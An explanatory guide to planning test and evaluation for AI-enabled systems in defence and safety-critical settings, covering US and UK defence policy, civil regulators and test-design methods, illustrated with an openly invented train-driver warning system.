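# Planning test and evaluation for AI systems in critical settings

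## What acceptance asks of testing, and how AI changes the task

Test and evaluation (T&E) means collecting data on how a system behaves under stated conditions (testing) and judging those data against stated criteria (evaluation). Engineers do it for aircraft, railway signals and medical devices before anyone relies on them. The results go to an acceptance authority, which decides whether a system may enter service. The authority may be a person or a body such as a ministry, regulator or military command. It seldom built the system but is accountable if the system fails, so it needs grounds for its decision that other people can check.

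Systems that contain artificial intelligence (AI) go through the same process, with most of the same vocabulary. However, inferring behaviour in service from a limited set of tests is less reliable for these systems, because the most widely used AI methods produce systems whose behaviour nobody wrote down.

### Who tests, who judges and who decides

Testing produces data, and evaluation applies judgement to them. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US agency for measurement and standards, treats testing as one of several methods of evaluation in its *Proposed Zero Draft for a Standard on AI Testing* (2025). Under that draft, testing has to follow a specified, repeatable procedure that measures defined characteristics. Testing and evaluation are often grouped with verification, which establishes whether a product meets its specification, and validation, which establishes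 whether it suits its intended use and so requires knowledge of the user and the setting. The vocabulary is still unsettled. When NIST issued a draft of *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026) in August, it asked readers to comment on the definitions of all four terms.

Deciding whether to put a system into use is separate from evaluating it. Richard, Frase and colleagues (2026), in *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control*, call this decision the determination to field and note that it typically rests with an authority outside the test organisation. That authority weighs the evaluators' judgement alongside operational need, cost and schedule. It may reasonably accept a system with known weaknesses because the alternative is worse, or refuse one that passed every test. But it can make that trade-off knowingly only if need and schedule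 have not already influenced the evaluation.

*Test and Evaluation Challenges in Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems* (2023), a National Academies study for the US Air Force, describes two traditional phases of testing. Developmental testing takes place during design and construction. It covers components, subsystems and the integration of hardware with software, and checks the result against the technical specification and the contract. Operational testing checks whether representative users can do their job with the whole system in conditions as close as possible to real ones. A system that passes developmental testing moves on to operational testing, and goes back if it fails there.

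American defence law keeps these roles unusually far apart. The U.S. Code defines operational test and evaluation as a field test under realistic combat conditions, with typical military users in mind, together with the evaluation of the results. It places the work under a Director who is independent of the officials responsible for buying weapons and who may take no responsibility for developmental testing beyond giving advice. A further section of the U.S. Code, *Operational test and evaluation of defense acquisition programs*, stops major weapons programmes from going beyond low-rate initial production, a limited early run, until they have completed initial operational testing. The contractor's employees may not take part in conducting that testing, except in roles they would also fill in combat, and the same section keeps the contractor out of setting the criteria. (The Department of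 Defense has issued separate procedures for AI, *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024).)

The Director approves the test plan beforehand and afterwards reports whether the testing was adequate and whether the items tested are effective and suitable. The department must wait for this independent report before its final decision to go beyond low-rate production, but even under this strict regime it may proceed if the report is unfavourable. If the department decides to put a system into operational use sooner, the Director reports as soon as practicable after that decision.

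### An invented example: warning train drivers

In an invented example, a railway wants to fit its trains with a camera system that warns the driver of people on the track. A forward-facing camera feeds a trained model, which marks any people it detects in each image. Other software then checks whether a marked person is on the track and, if so, sounds an alarm in the cab. The driver decides whether to brake. For acceptance, the supplier claims that the system misses at most 1 in 1,000 encounters within its operating conditions.

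An encounter is one occasion when the train approaches a person on the track. A miss is an encounter in which the driver gets no alarm early enough to act on. The operating conditions are the stated range of environments, inputs and uses for which the system is meant to work, which in this example are named lines, a top speed, and ranges of light and weather. The railway, the supplier and the limit of 1 in 1,000 are made up.

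Real railways face a similar problem. Tagiew and Balaji (2025) explain in *Measuring Train Driver Performance as Key to Approval of Driverless Trains* that European Union rules allow a simplified route to safety approval for a computer vision system whose functions and interfaces are similar to those of the driver it replaces. Human drivers could therefore serve as the benchmark, but there were few published measurements of how well they detect obstacles. Tagiew and Balaji added 711 measurements of reaction time and distance to the obstacle, from controlled experiments that varied speed, obstacle size and colour contrast. Neither quantity is a miss rate, so a railway would need a further step of reasoning to justify a limit like the invented 1 in 1,000 by comparison with drivers.

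The trained model is only one part of the hypothetical system, so testing the model alone does not test the whole system. The National Academies distinguish an AI element, such as a target detector inside a larger program, from an independent system, which combines such elements with other components, and from a joint system, in which a human and a machine achieve together what neither could alone. Here, the person detector is an element, and the camera unit with its alarm is an independent system. The unit and the driver form a joint system, because stopping the train in time depends on both.

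Rail research shows the gap between testing a component and testing the train. The safe.trAIn project aimed to build a safety case for a driverless regional train, and *Landscape of AI safety concerns* (2024) examines one component, a model that labels each pixel of a camera image 1 if it belongs to the track and 0 otherwise. A tester can score such a model pixel by pixel without learning whether the train would behave safely. *Using Formal Models, Safety Shields and Certified Control* (2024) describes simulations of a whole train whose controller relied on a trained signal detector. The detector often reported stop signals where there were none, and without protective software the train always halted before the first false signal and went no further. With added software that stored the signals' locations, a missed signal caused a safe stop, but where that protection did not apply, the train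 could run past a signal the detector had missed.

A train that cannot move will never overrun a signal, so counting only overruns would have made the unprotected version look better than it was. The invented acceptance claim has the same weakness, because a unit that sounded its alarm constantly would miss nobody but would be useless. The railway therefore also needs a limit on false alarms.

Testers also can't work out the system's miss rate from the model's alone. Suppose the hypothetical person detector fails on 1 image in 10, and the system has three images of each person before it is too late to warn. If the failures were independent, the detector would fail on all three images in 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 of encounters, or 1 in 1,000. But the three images show the same person in the same light a moment apart. If the detector fails because of a dark coat against a dark embankment, it will probably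 fail on all three, and the system's miss rate could stay close to 1 in 10.

### Claims, evidence and argument

In *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* (2025), Kapusta and colleagues at the US Department of Defense and two research organisations define assurance as grounds for sufficient confidence that a system, within its defined scope, will achieve its intended outcomes without unacceptable risk. They base those grounds on explicit claims. Richard and colleagues list three parts: a claim about what must be true, evidence relevant to that claim, and an argument for why evidence gathered under particular conditions supports a claim about the system in service. Engineers call the structured combination of these parts an assurance case.

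In the invented train example, the claim is the limit of 1 in 1,000. The evidence might be the records of several thousand staged encounters with dummies on a closed test line. The argument has to show that a dummy looks enough like a person to the camera, that the mix of staged situations resembles the mix on the real lines, and that the unit on the test train is the same as those that will go into every cab. If the railway staged every encounter on dry days but the operating conditions include rain, the argument fails, even though the claim is precise and the records are true. Richard and colleagues regard this kind of failure as the chief danger with newer AI systems, because an organisation can complete all the required paperwork without examining whether the evidence supports the claim.

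An acceptance authority cannot repeat every test, so it depends on evidence that outsiders can check. They can check evidence when it comes with a stated claim, an identified test article, a recorded method, data that others can examine, and a criterion set before the test. Most of these requirements are already widely accepted. NIST's definition of evaluation includes documented criteria and a documented methodology, and Kapusta and colleagues want testers, operators and senior decision-makers to see which data or analyses support each claim.

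The test article is the exact version and configuration that the testers used. For the hypothetical warning system, it consists of the model file, the camera and lens, the surrounding software and the alarm threshold, since changing any of them could affect the miss rate. The recorded method lets another team repeat the trial or find its flaws. Access to the data matters because summaries leave out how choices were made, such as who decided that an alarm came early enough.

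Fixing the criterion beforehand also guards against choosing which trials count after seeing the result. Suppose the invented system misses 4 people in 3,000 staged encounters, a rate of 1.33 per 1,000, which is above the limit. Someone then notices that two of the missed dummies were lying flat, which nobody had considered a normal encounter, and proposes excluding those trials. The rate falls to 2 in 2,998, or about 0.67 per 1,000, which is within the limit. The exclusion may be reasonable, but nobody can now tell whether anyone would have thought of it if the original result had been good.

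Checkable evidence can still be weak or irrelevant, but it gives others a chance to discover that. Evaluation practice remains immature even for language models, the heavily studied systems behind chatbots. When NIST introduced draft guidance in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* in early 2026, it wrote that consistent practices for valid, transparent and reproducible AI evaluations "are only beginning to emerge".

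### How learned behaviour complicates the task

The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) treats programs that follow rules written by people, such as expert systems, as "just software", with the ordinary problems of software testing. The difficulties that are new to testing AI come almost entirely from machine learning. In machine learning, developers run a process that derives a procedure from many examples and corrects the procedure when its outputs are wrong.

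A trained model contains no written rules to inspect. Computer vision models may have hundreds of millions of parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, and these generally have no clear meaning in terms of the task. A reviewer of a rule-based alarm could find the line of code that handles low light and test on either side of its threshold, but the person detector in the invented train system has no such line.

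The model's behaviour depends instead on its training data, and no collection of data is complete. The National Academies call it a certainty that deployed models will meet conditions absent from their training data and behave in unanticipated ways. Kapusta and colleagues add that testers may need more test data than they can feasibly collect. Training and test data can also lack the same conditions. If the invented supplier gathers images over one mild winter and divides them into a training set and a test set, neither contains deep snow, so a high test score would not show how the model performs in it.

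Engineers have always had to generalise from a limited number of test points, even for ordinary software, but they usually had a reason to trust their predictions between those points. The Department of Defense gives the example of an aircraft, whose performance mostly changes smoothly with altitude and speed, and where physics predicts the exception near the speed of sound. Most uses of machine learning have no comparable theory for predicting where abrupt changes will occur. Small changes in input can produce sharply different outputs, and failures can be scattered across normal operating conditions as well as at the edges. Test designs that interpolate between selected points therefore tend to make these systems look more predictable than they are.

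The guidebook recommends characterising average and worst-case performance separately, using planned statistical experiments for the average and a deliberate search for failures for the worst case. The invented train claim covers only average performance. Suppose 1 encounter in 2,000 involves a person lying on the track, and the system misses every one. Those misses use up only half of the permitted 1 in 1,000, so the system could meet its acceptance claim while giving no protection to people lying on the track.

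Developers retrain models as conditions change, and earlier test results may no longer hold afterwards. The National Academies conclude that a clean break between developmental and operational testing, which served aircraft well for 70 years, fails for AI. The committee wants testing to continue throughout a cycle of training, deployment and retraining. This fits how developers work but is hard to reconcile with acceptance, which needs a fixed test article. Even when a model stays fixed, the conditions around it can change, which is a form of drift and one reason NIST treats evaluation results as time-bound. Richard and colleagues observe that an AI agent under test, which pursues a goal over many steps and often keeps a memory, can change from one week to the next with no declared update.

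In the invented case, suppose the supplier retrains the person detector on snow images a month after acceptance. Detection in snow may well improve, but retraining can change any of the parameters, including those that detection at dusk depends on. The trials also tested a version that no longer runs in the cab. The railway has to repeat them or obtain an argument, supported by its own evidence, that the old results still apply.

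## What accepting authorities require in writing

The U.S. Code determines who judges the operational testing of American weapons. DoD Manual 5000.101, which the Department of Defense issued in December 2024, specifies the contents of a test plan for AI. *DoDI 5000.98 and DoDM Information*, from the office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E), lists it as one of five manuals that accompany a general instruction on operational testing. The manual applies to AI-enabled and autonomous systems on all of the department's acquisition routes.

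### The test strategy under DoD Manual 5000.101

A programme records its overall approach in a test strategy, and the test organisations write more detailed plans for the tests. The manual lists eleven requirements for the strategy. Two risk assessments, one for the level of testing and one for the risks to the mission, come first and inform how much testing the programme does. Programmes have to quantify these risks only "where possible". In the invented train example, a person the system misses may die, while a false alarm causes a delay of a few minutes, so the railway would have reason to use most of its track time to test encounters with people.

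The strategy must include data cards and model cards. A data card records where a dataset came from, how people collected and labelled it, and what it is for. A data card for the invented person detector would show that all its images came from one mild winter. A model card describes a model's intended uses, its measured performance under various conditions, and how that performance was measured. Both kinds of card are descriptions, usually by the developer, that can help testers decide where to look for trouble but do not establish that the model works.

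The required metrics include accuracy, precision and recall. Suppose a detector processes 100,000 images, 1,000 of which contain a person. It marks a person in 1,100 images, correctly in 990 of them.

- Recall is the share of real cases that the model finds: 990 / 1,000, or 99%.
- Precision is the share of its positive results that are correct: 990 / 1,100, or 90%.
- Accuracy is the share of all results that are correct. The detector is right about 990 images with people and 98,890 without, which gives 99.88%.

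A detector that never marked anyone would still have 99% accuracy on these images, with a recall of zero. Accuracy alone is therefore almost useless when the dangerous event is rare. Even recall is measured per image, whereas the hypothetical acceptance claim is about encounters. The manual addresses this problem in general terms by requiring the strategy to explain how the programme will derive further metrics that fit the system's requirements and mission.

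The manual calls for simulation when conditions are too rare or too dangerous to stage. The strategy must describe the simulations and how the programme will verify and validate them. Under a separate requirement, validation must focus on how faithfully the simulated setting represents the system's performance and its environment. The railway could not stage a child running in front of a train, but a simulated child is useful only if the camera model responds to it roughly as the real camera would.

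The strategy also needs a plan for evaluating the human and the machine as a team, and must show that the system conforms to the department's ethical principles for AI. A safety evaluation strategy must cover the critical functions that AI performs. The programme must identify which measures it will need to re-evaluate in service, since sensors, data feeds and threats change. A monitoring plan must include ways to spot changes in the design or environment that may call for more testing. Such plans can't be taken for granted. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) describes a congressional watchdog's survey in which three of 10 project officials did not know whether their systems would be monitored after deployment.

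The detailed test plans must also explain how the test data relate to the training data, which data are real and which synthetic, and when, how and how often the developer trains the model, including any training during the test. These details help identify exactly what is being tested. If the invented supplier adjusted the person detector every evening of a two-week trial, the railway would need to know which version was running during each encounter.

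The manual requires the test organisations to define the space in which the system will operate, collect evidence, and develop "the rationale for system performance across the full space". This rationale is effectively an argument, although the manual prescribes no structure for it and does not list an assurance case among the contents of the strategy.

### Access to data and models

Testers cannot check a data card without access to the data it describes. The manual therefore makes the programme manager, who runs the acquisition, responsible for ensuring that the test team can obtain the developer's datasets, the trained models and the rights to use them.

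The test organisations work with the programme manager on the contract. They seek access to the developer's computing environment and version-tracking system, the training and validation data, the models with their trained parameters, and the choices made in training. This access must be detailed enough for them to evaluate the developer's own performance results. They also seek the developer's safety and software assurance documents, software emulations that can stand in for equipment, and the documents that specify how components exchange data. The last two let a test team connect a model to a simulation without waiting for the finished product.

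A supplier has little reason to grant such access once the buyer has committed to the purchase. If the invented railway had ordered only camera units and a summary of results, the supplier could decline to show its training images, and the railway might never learn about the mild winter. The manual lists the contract subjects on which testers should give input, but it contains no model clause and leaves the programme to negotiate the terms. The developer gets less access in return, because the test organisations must withhold some test data from it.

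### Systems outside the manual

The manual focuses on supervised learning, in which developers train a model on examples labelled with the correct answer. It expressly excludes "reinforcement learning, generative AI, and other advanced types of AI". In reinforcement learning, a model learns to make a sequence of choices to reach a goal. Generative AI, which includes large language models, produces new text, images or other content.

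The department's stated reason is that test procedures for these methods are not yet mature. Part of the problem seems to be that the required metrics, such as accuracy, precision and recall, depend on someone being able to mark each output right or wrong. A tester can do this when a system reports whether an image contains a person. It is much harder for one move in a long manoeuvre by an autonomous vehicle, or for a summary of an intelligence report that is accurate in every sentence but omits the important point. The manual's scope is not entirely clear-cut, since it tells testers to allow for "hallucinations", a fault mostly associated with the generative systems it excludes.

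The department committed to updating the manual once procedures matured. The Department of War's *DoW Manuals & Publications*, the official list under the department's new name, had entries as recent as 10 July 2026. It showed the manual with its original date and no changes, so the exclusions still applied at that point.

Operational testing still applies to excluded systems, because the general instruction covers all of the department's systems. But their programmes have no requirements written for the kind of AI they use. Newer procurement rules do address language models. According to MeriTalk's *DOD Sets Contract Requirements for Procuring ‘Unbiased’ AI*, contracting officials may require model documentation and a way to report faulty outputs, and for riskier uses may seek information about training and evaluations. These requirements serve federal principles on factual accuracy and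 ideological neutrality. A vendor could meet those rules without evidence that its model helps a military staff make better decisions.

### Guidance for developmental testing

Two guidebooks from a different office cover testing during development. The February 2025 guidebook on AI-enabled systems, cited in the previous section for its account of machine learning, provides methods rather than requirements like those in the manual. In it, the Department of Defense takes the position that comprehensive testing is no longer feasible for many AI components, and proposes four responses. Testers should join a project at its start and use formal methods, which prove properties mathematically, alongside physical tests. They should also help write testable requirements and inform the concept of employment, which describes how forces will use the system.

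The advice is that a requirement must be testable in principle and that there must also be a workable test programme that could support the evaluation. The invented limit of 1 miss in 1,000 encounters meets the first condition, because anyone can count misses. Whether it meets the second depends on how many encounters the railway can afford to stage. The railway should find that out before the figure goes into a contract.

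The guidebook also incorporates four frameworks that the department's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office announced in CDAO (2024), one each for testing models, human-systems integration, systems integration and operations. For the invented warning system, they would separately cover the person detector, the driver's use of the alarm, the unit's connection to the train, and the performance of equipped trains on real lines. The division is useful mainly for checking a plan, since a programme with excellent results for the detector may have none in the other three areas.

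A second guidebook, the Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (September 2025), covers military systems that act physically without continuous human control. Removing the operator shifts responsibility for safety from the user towards the designer, developer and tester. It also makes requirements harder to write, because the system must choose its own actions in situations that nobody listed in advance. The difficulties identified in the guidebook include requirements too vague to test and "black box" components whose performance in untested scenarios is unknown.

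Its recommendations include breaking a mission into parts and testing repeatedly as the parts are combined, recording the software's internal decisions, and certifying a system for particular tasks. It recommends run-time assurance, in which other software monitors the system in use and limits its actions. It also recommends assurance cases, which are not on the manual's list.

Neither guidebook fills the gap that the manual leaves. The first defers generative AI and a fuller treatment of reinforcement learning to later releases. The second covers both machine-learning and rule-based AI but excludes decision aids that do not act physically. A military version of the invented warning system would fall outside it, because the driver applies the brakes. The guidebooks also lack the manual's force, and the second states that it is "not a directive". Even the manual's force is limited, because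 a board created in January 2026 can waive testing requirements not set by statute, according to War on the Rocks' *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System*.

### British defence and the civil regulators

Britain's defence policy applies much more widely. The Ministry of Defence's *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024), known as JSP 936, covers reinforcement learning for command and control, and language models for human resources work. It excludes everyday tools such as predictive text, and office assistants whose output carries little risk. The ministry could cover so much because it required less detail. Its cover note describes the policy as in many ways an "aiming point or ideal end state", since many of the supporting tools were still in development. Teams that cannot comply must assess and manage the additional risk.

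The ministry has a requirement worth copying elsewhere for when it buys a civilian robotic or autonomous system. The project must identify how military operating conditions differ from those the system was designed for, and test the AI for any loss of performance. The invented railway would need to do the same if its supplier had developed the person detector for trams in a city, where people stand closer to the camera and vehicles move more slowly.

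JSP 936 relies on existing safety processes. *Implementing Dependable AI in Defence*, a summary by the law firm Burges Salmon, says that projects fold AI risks into the wider safety case (an assurance case about safety) and that suppliers must provide assurance, including about the origin of their data. A later Burges Salmon summary describes "system cards" that record risks and context for the complete system, because model cards alone do not show them. Outsiders can read the directive but not all of the accompanying guidance. *Supporting Resources*, a page produced with the ministry's research laboratory, notes that the second part, an ethical risk assessment toolkit, is not public.

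The civil regimes differ most on whether the applicant must write an argument or show compliance with a list of objectives. Several instruments in the table were still drafts at the dates shown, so anyone relying on them should check for a later version.

| Field and document | Who accepts | Evidence expected | Assurance case required? | Legal status and date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US defence: DoD Manual 5000.101 | The official who takes the acquisition decision, informed by the Director's report | Test strategy, test results, access to data and models | Not among the listed contents of the strategy | Department policy, December 2024; no change listed by July 2026 |
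| UK defence: JSP 936 Part 1 | Risk owners in the ministry | Evidence in proportion to the reliance placed on the system; supplier assurance | AI risks go into the wider safety case | Mandatory internal policy, November 2024 |
| Aviation: proposals of the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) | EASA, for aircraft designs in the EU | Safety assessment and "learning assurance", meaning documented control of data, training and verification | Not under that name; applicants show that they meet objectives | Proposal for consultation, November 2025 |
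| Aviation: ED-324/ARP6983 | Aviation authorities, if they recognise the standard | Records of a controlled development process for machine learning | Not under that name | Industry standard, still in draft in 2025 |
| Automated driving: UL 4600 | No public authority; developers and independent assessors apply it | A safety case covering design, testing and operation | Yes | Voluntary standard, third edition, 2023 |
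| Automated driving: global regulation of the UN Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE) | National approval authorities; manufacturers certify their own vehicles in some countries | Audit of safety management, a safety case, track and road tests, monitoring in service | Yes, in the draft | Draft, scheduled for a vote in June 2026 |
| Medical devices: US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) | The FDA, for devices that need its review | Description of the model and its data, validation of performance, risk management | Not in general | Review is required by statute; guidance specific to AI-enabled devices was a draft in January 2025 |

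A list of objectives makes applicants easier to compare, but an applicant can meet every objective and still leave a hazard that the people who wrote the list did not foresee. A safety case requires the developer to explain why its particular system is safe in the conditions where it will be used. The quality of that explanation depends heavily on the people who write and review it, and a reviewer with little time may accept a fluent argument based on poor evidence.

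Many medical devices reach the American market because the manufacturer shows that they are substantially equivalent to a device already on sale. The older device provides a benchmark where an absolute standard would be hard to justify, as human drivers might for automated trains, but the result then depends on how good the older device was.

### Thresholds and sufficiency

The American manual sets no maximum error rate, minimum number of trials or required level of statistical confidence. It instructs the test organisations to define criteria for adequate testing and gives two measures as examples. One is how far the test data differ from the training data, and the other is whether combinations of features found in real use also appear in the test data. The manual gives no threshold for either measure.

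Neither measure has an obvious right value. If the invented railway tests its detector on images almost identical to the training images, the result will overstate the detector's performance. A test set full of blizzards and floodlit events will differ greatly from the training data but will not represent conditions on the line.

In Britain the Ministry of Defence provides no scale of dependability. Its directive requires confidence in a system to match the reliance that users place on it, and the risk owners judge whether the evidence is adequate. Because the directive covers both personnel software and autonomous vehicles, a single error rate would be far too strict for some systems and dangerously loose for others. But the risk owners who judge the evidence belong to the organisation that wants the system. *AI Assurance in UK Defence* (Farrow, 2026) reviewed the directive's requirements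 and identified eight areas of practical difficulty, including the adequacy of evidence and argument.

Aviation does have numerical targets: for large aeroplanes, regulators expect a catastrophic failure condition to occur no more than about once in a billion flight hours. This target specifies how safe the aircraft must be, but not how to show that a trained model is good enough for its role in the aircraft. The Military Aviation Authority (2025), which regulates British military flying, warns that AI may bring safety risks that are difficult to quantify in the system's safety case. It concluded that it could not yet prescribe how to resolve these risks without "architectural mitigation", meaning protection built into the design of the surrounding system.

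UL 4600 requires a safety case but sets no pass mark for a vehicle's performance on the road. The invented railway could therefore adopt a standard with a more demanding format, produce every card, strategy and monitoring plan described here, and still not know whether 1 miss in 1,000 encounters is safe enough, or whether 3,000 staged encounters are enough to support that figure. The railway has to state in its own plan the miss rate it will accept, the number of encounters it will stage and the confidence it needs, with reasons that the acceptance authority can examine before the trials begin.

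## Deciding what to test

A planner works backwards from the decision that the acceptance authority has to make, and states it specifically enough to show what to test. In the invented train example, the question could be whether the railway may fit version 1 of the unit to every train on three named lines, with drivers still required to watch the track. The tests must then use version 1, cover all three lines and involve drivers. Asking only whether the warning system is good would not lead to any particular test. The planner should also write down which results would lead to a refusal, because a test can inform the decision only if some result would change it.

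The Department of Defense's guidebook on autonomous systems sets out eight steps for planning tests. Planners begin with the concerns of the people who will rely on the results, then break the mission and the system into parts. Next they plan repeated rounds of testing, list the inputs and outputs, find out what testers can control, and arrange how to process the data. They don't build a table of test cases until the seventh step.

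### From harms to pass criteria

The planner needs a list of the ways the system could cause harm or fail at its task. System-theoretic process analysis, one method the department recommends, treats a system as a set of controllers that issue commands. For each command, analysts ask what would happen if it never came, came when it should not, came at the wrong time, lasted too long, or ended too soon. They can ask the same questions about the alarm in the invented train system, and each answer suggests something to measure. The figures below are made up.

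| Failure | Possible harm | Pass criterion |
|---|---|---|
| No alarm, or an alarm less than 8 seconds before the train would reach the person | The train hits someone | At most 1 in 1,000 encounters |
| Alarm with nobody on the track | Needless braking; drivers start to ignore the alarm | At most 1 in 50 hours of driving |
| Alarm stops while the person is still there | The driver releases the brake | None in the staged tests |
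| Unit stops working unnoticed | The driver relies on a dead system | Warning light within 5 seconds in every test |

The operating conditions also have to be specific enough for a tester to tell whether a trial falls inside them, for example "snowfall with visibility of at least 400 metres" rather than "bad weather".

An average can hide poor performance for one group, as in the earlier example of people lying on the track. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (Wiesbrock, 2026) describes a hypothetical detector that is allowed to miss at most 1 person in 100 million. It misses 1 in 10 billion people with light skin and 1 in 50 million with dark skin. If the two groups are equally common, the average is almost exactly 1 in 100 million, so the detector roughly meets the requirement even though its miss rate is 200 times higher for people with dark skin. The remedy is to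 apply the limit to each group separately and test each one. The railway could do the same for people lying on the track.

### Judging a single result

Each test then needs what engineers call a test oracle, the rule or person that decides whether the system was right. For a staged encounter in the invented example, the oracle can be simple, since the testers know where they put the dummy and a clock shows whether the alarm came 8 seconds ahead. Judging footage from ordinary journeys is harder, because nobody recorded who was on the line. A reviewer has to decide whether a dark shape is a person, and whether someone with one foot on the ballast counts as being on the track.

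Machine learning makes this problem worse, because developers use it mostly for tasks where nobody can write adequate rules. If no rule can identify a person in an image, no rule can check a detector's answer. Wiesbrock and Großmann (2024), in *Outline of an Independent Systematic Blackbox Test for ML-based Systems*, describe how a German railway research project avoids this problem. The project generates scenes in a three-dimensional simulation, so testers know the true position of every object without labelling images. However, someone must also show that the simulated images resemble real ones.

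Metamorphic testing compares outputs for related inputs, so the tester doesn't need to know the correct answer. If the detector marks a person in an image, it should still mark that person when the tester darkens the image slightly. This makes test cases easy to produce, but a detector that misses the person in both versions passes. Wiesbrock objects that the method relies on the quality of the existing training data and so cannot expose a bias in that data.

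### Classes and boundaries

Testers cannot try every speed or light level, so they divide each factor into ranges and test one or a few values from each. A range is an equivalence class if any value in it would work equally well as a test. For a car's braking system, Wiesbrock and Großmann divide speed into 0 to 5, 5 to 30, 30 to 80 and 80 to 200 km/h. Using these ranges means assuming that a test at 35 km/h would have the same outcome as one at 72 km/h.

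That assumption is too strong for a trained model, which may detect one person at dusk and overlook another who looks much the same. Wiesbrock and Großmann therefore weaken it, putting two cases in the same class if they have the same *probability* of failure. They say planners should keep dividing classes until they expect this to hold. In his later report, Wiesbrock concedes that hardly anyone could do this systematically with realistic resources, and recommends dividing the classes as finely as the team can manage.

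Boundary cases sit at or just beside the edges of classes, where ordinary software often contains mistakes such as "less than" in place of "at most". Such mistakes are easy to make. In the braking example, a speed of exactly 5 km/h falls into two ranges. In the invented train system, obvious boundaries are the lowest permitted visibility, the top speed, and the distance at which 8 seconds of warning are only just possible. However, a trained model's behaviour may change somewhere else. If the planner separates day from dusk at sunset, the detector may start to fail 20 minutes earlier, so testers should take several values within a class as well as at its edges.

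### Covering pairs of conditions

Failures often need two conditions at once. The invented detector might cope with dusk and with rain but not with rain at dusk. Suppose the railway chooses four factors with three levels each:

- light: day, dusk or night
- weather: dry, rain or snow
- distance at which the person comes into view: 200, 400 or 800 metres
- posture: standing, crouching or lying

There are 3 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 81 combinations. Combinatorial testing reduces the number of tests by requiring only that every combination of levels for any few factors appears somewhere in the test set. In pairwise testing, every level of each factor must appear at least once with every level of each other factor. The following nine tests achieve this.

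| Test | Light | Weather | Distance | Posture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Day | Dry | 200 m | Standing |
| 2 | Day | Rain | 400 m | Lying |
| 3 | Day | Snow | 800 m | Crouching |
| 4 | Dusk | Dry | 400 m | Crouching |
| 5 | Dusk | Rain | 800 m | Standing |
| 6 | Dusk | Snow | 200 m | Lying |
| 7 | Night | Dry | 800 m | Lying |
| 8 | Night | Rain | 200 m | Crouching |
| 9 | Night | Snow | 400 m | Standing |

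Four factors form six pairs. Each factor has three levels, so each pair has nine combinations of levels, for a total of 54. Each test covers six of these combinations, one for each pair of factors, and nine tests cover all 54 without repetition. Fewer than nine tests would not be enough, because light and weather alone have nine combinations.

The reduction in the number of tests grows quickly with the number of factors. Twenty factors at three levels have about 3.5 billion combinations, yet a couple of dozen tests can cover every pair of factor levels. The Department of Defense estimates the possible conditions and scenarios for an autonomous system at "billions to trillions of combinations". Its list includes ten weather factors, along with terrain, traffic and enemy action.

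The nine tests include only 36 of the 108 three-way combinations. The other 72 can be found from the tests, eight from each. Four of the eight combine the test's light and weather with a different distance or posture, and four combine its distance and posture with a different light or weather. Test 9, for example, has a person standing at 400 metres at night in snow. The railway's tests therefore never combine night and snow with a person who is crouching or lying, or who comes into view at 200 or 800 metres. They also never include a person standing at 400 metres by day, at dusk, in dry weather or in rain.

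For people lying on the track, the tests cover rain by day, snow at dusk and dry weather at night. They omit the other six combinations of these weather conditions and times of day.

Whether these gaps matter depends on how many factors must combine to cause a failure. *Systematic Training and Testing for Machine Learning Using Combinatorial Interaction Testing* (2022) reports that a limited number of interactions among components accounts for nearly all failures in ordinary software. That finding may not hold for trained models, whose outputs can change sharply with a small change in input. In the invented example, a set of 27 tests could cover every three-way combination, but most such sets would still miss a failure that requires four factors to be at particular levels.

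### Ranking cases by risk

Pairwise selection treats all combinations as equally important, so the planner also has to rank them by risk. Suppose the invented railway expects 200 encounters a year with people standing on the track in daylight and 2 with people lying on it at night. Before testing, its engineers guess that the system would miss 1 in 2,000 of the people standing in daylight and 1 in 5 of those lying on the track at night. That would mean 0.1 misses a year in daylight and 0.4 at night. A miss may be fatal in either case, so the railway should first test how well the system detects people lying on the track at night, even though these encounters are a hundred times rarer.

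The railway can cover every three-way combination that involves a lying person by adding six tests, which repeat tests 1, 3, 4, 5, 8 and 9 with the dummy lying down. The resulting 15 tests still leave out 54 three-way combinations that don't involve a lying person. The guesses about miss rates will probably be wrong, so the railway should rank the cases again after the first results. One trial per case can reveal a gross failure, but establishing a failure rate takes many more.

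### Modelling how often conditions occur

The nine tests were chosen to find failures, so their overall score would be a poor estimate of performance in service. Wiesbrock illustrates this with a classifier that recognises 95% of cats and 85% of dogs. One tester uses 900 cats and 100 dogs and reports an accuracy of 94%. Another reverses the numbers and reports 86%. The ratio of cats to dogs in Germany is about 4 to 3, which gives an accuracy of 90.7%. Both testers measured correctly, but neither used the operational profile, which is how often each kind of situation occurs in real use.

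In a September 2026 technical report, Wiesbrock proposes writing that profile down as a "probabilistically extended ontology". An ontology here is a structured list of the things that can occur within the operating conditions, with their properties and the classes of values those properties can take. The extension gives each combination of classes a probability. Testers then draw cases at random according to these probabilities and use standard statistical formulas to calculate how many they need.

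Modellers can't enter billions of probabilities by hand, so they enter how often each property takes each value on its own, such as the share of days with snow, and describe how properties depend on one another. An algorithm then finds joint probabilities that preserve the individual shares and follow the stated dependencies as closely as possible. Dependencies can make a large difference. If 30% of the invented railway's encounters happen at night and 2% happen in snow, treating the two as independent gives 0.6% for snow at night. But snow falls in winter, when nights are long. If 60% of the encounters in snow happen at night, the true figure is 1.2%.

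The report's worked example is a railway for automatic trains. Its model first picks a type of line, with a probability of 0.1 for urban lines and 0.4 for freight. It then assembles a track from three to seven sections, each with a length, a curvature and a direction, and makes long, gently curved sections more likely on high-speed lines. It adds weather, signals, stations, woods and road crossings in the same way. The only moving objects are the train and cars on the roads. Wiesbrock leaves it to the reader to add pedestrians, so the model could not yet generate tests for the invented warning system.

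The example shows that such a model can be built, but not that it leads to better acceptance decisions. Many of its probabilities are placeholders, such as uniform distributions. Wiesbrock calls the model used in a related research project rudimentary, and his comparison with conventional methods is still to come. He also works for a testing company.

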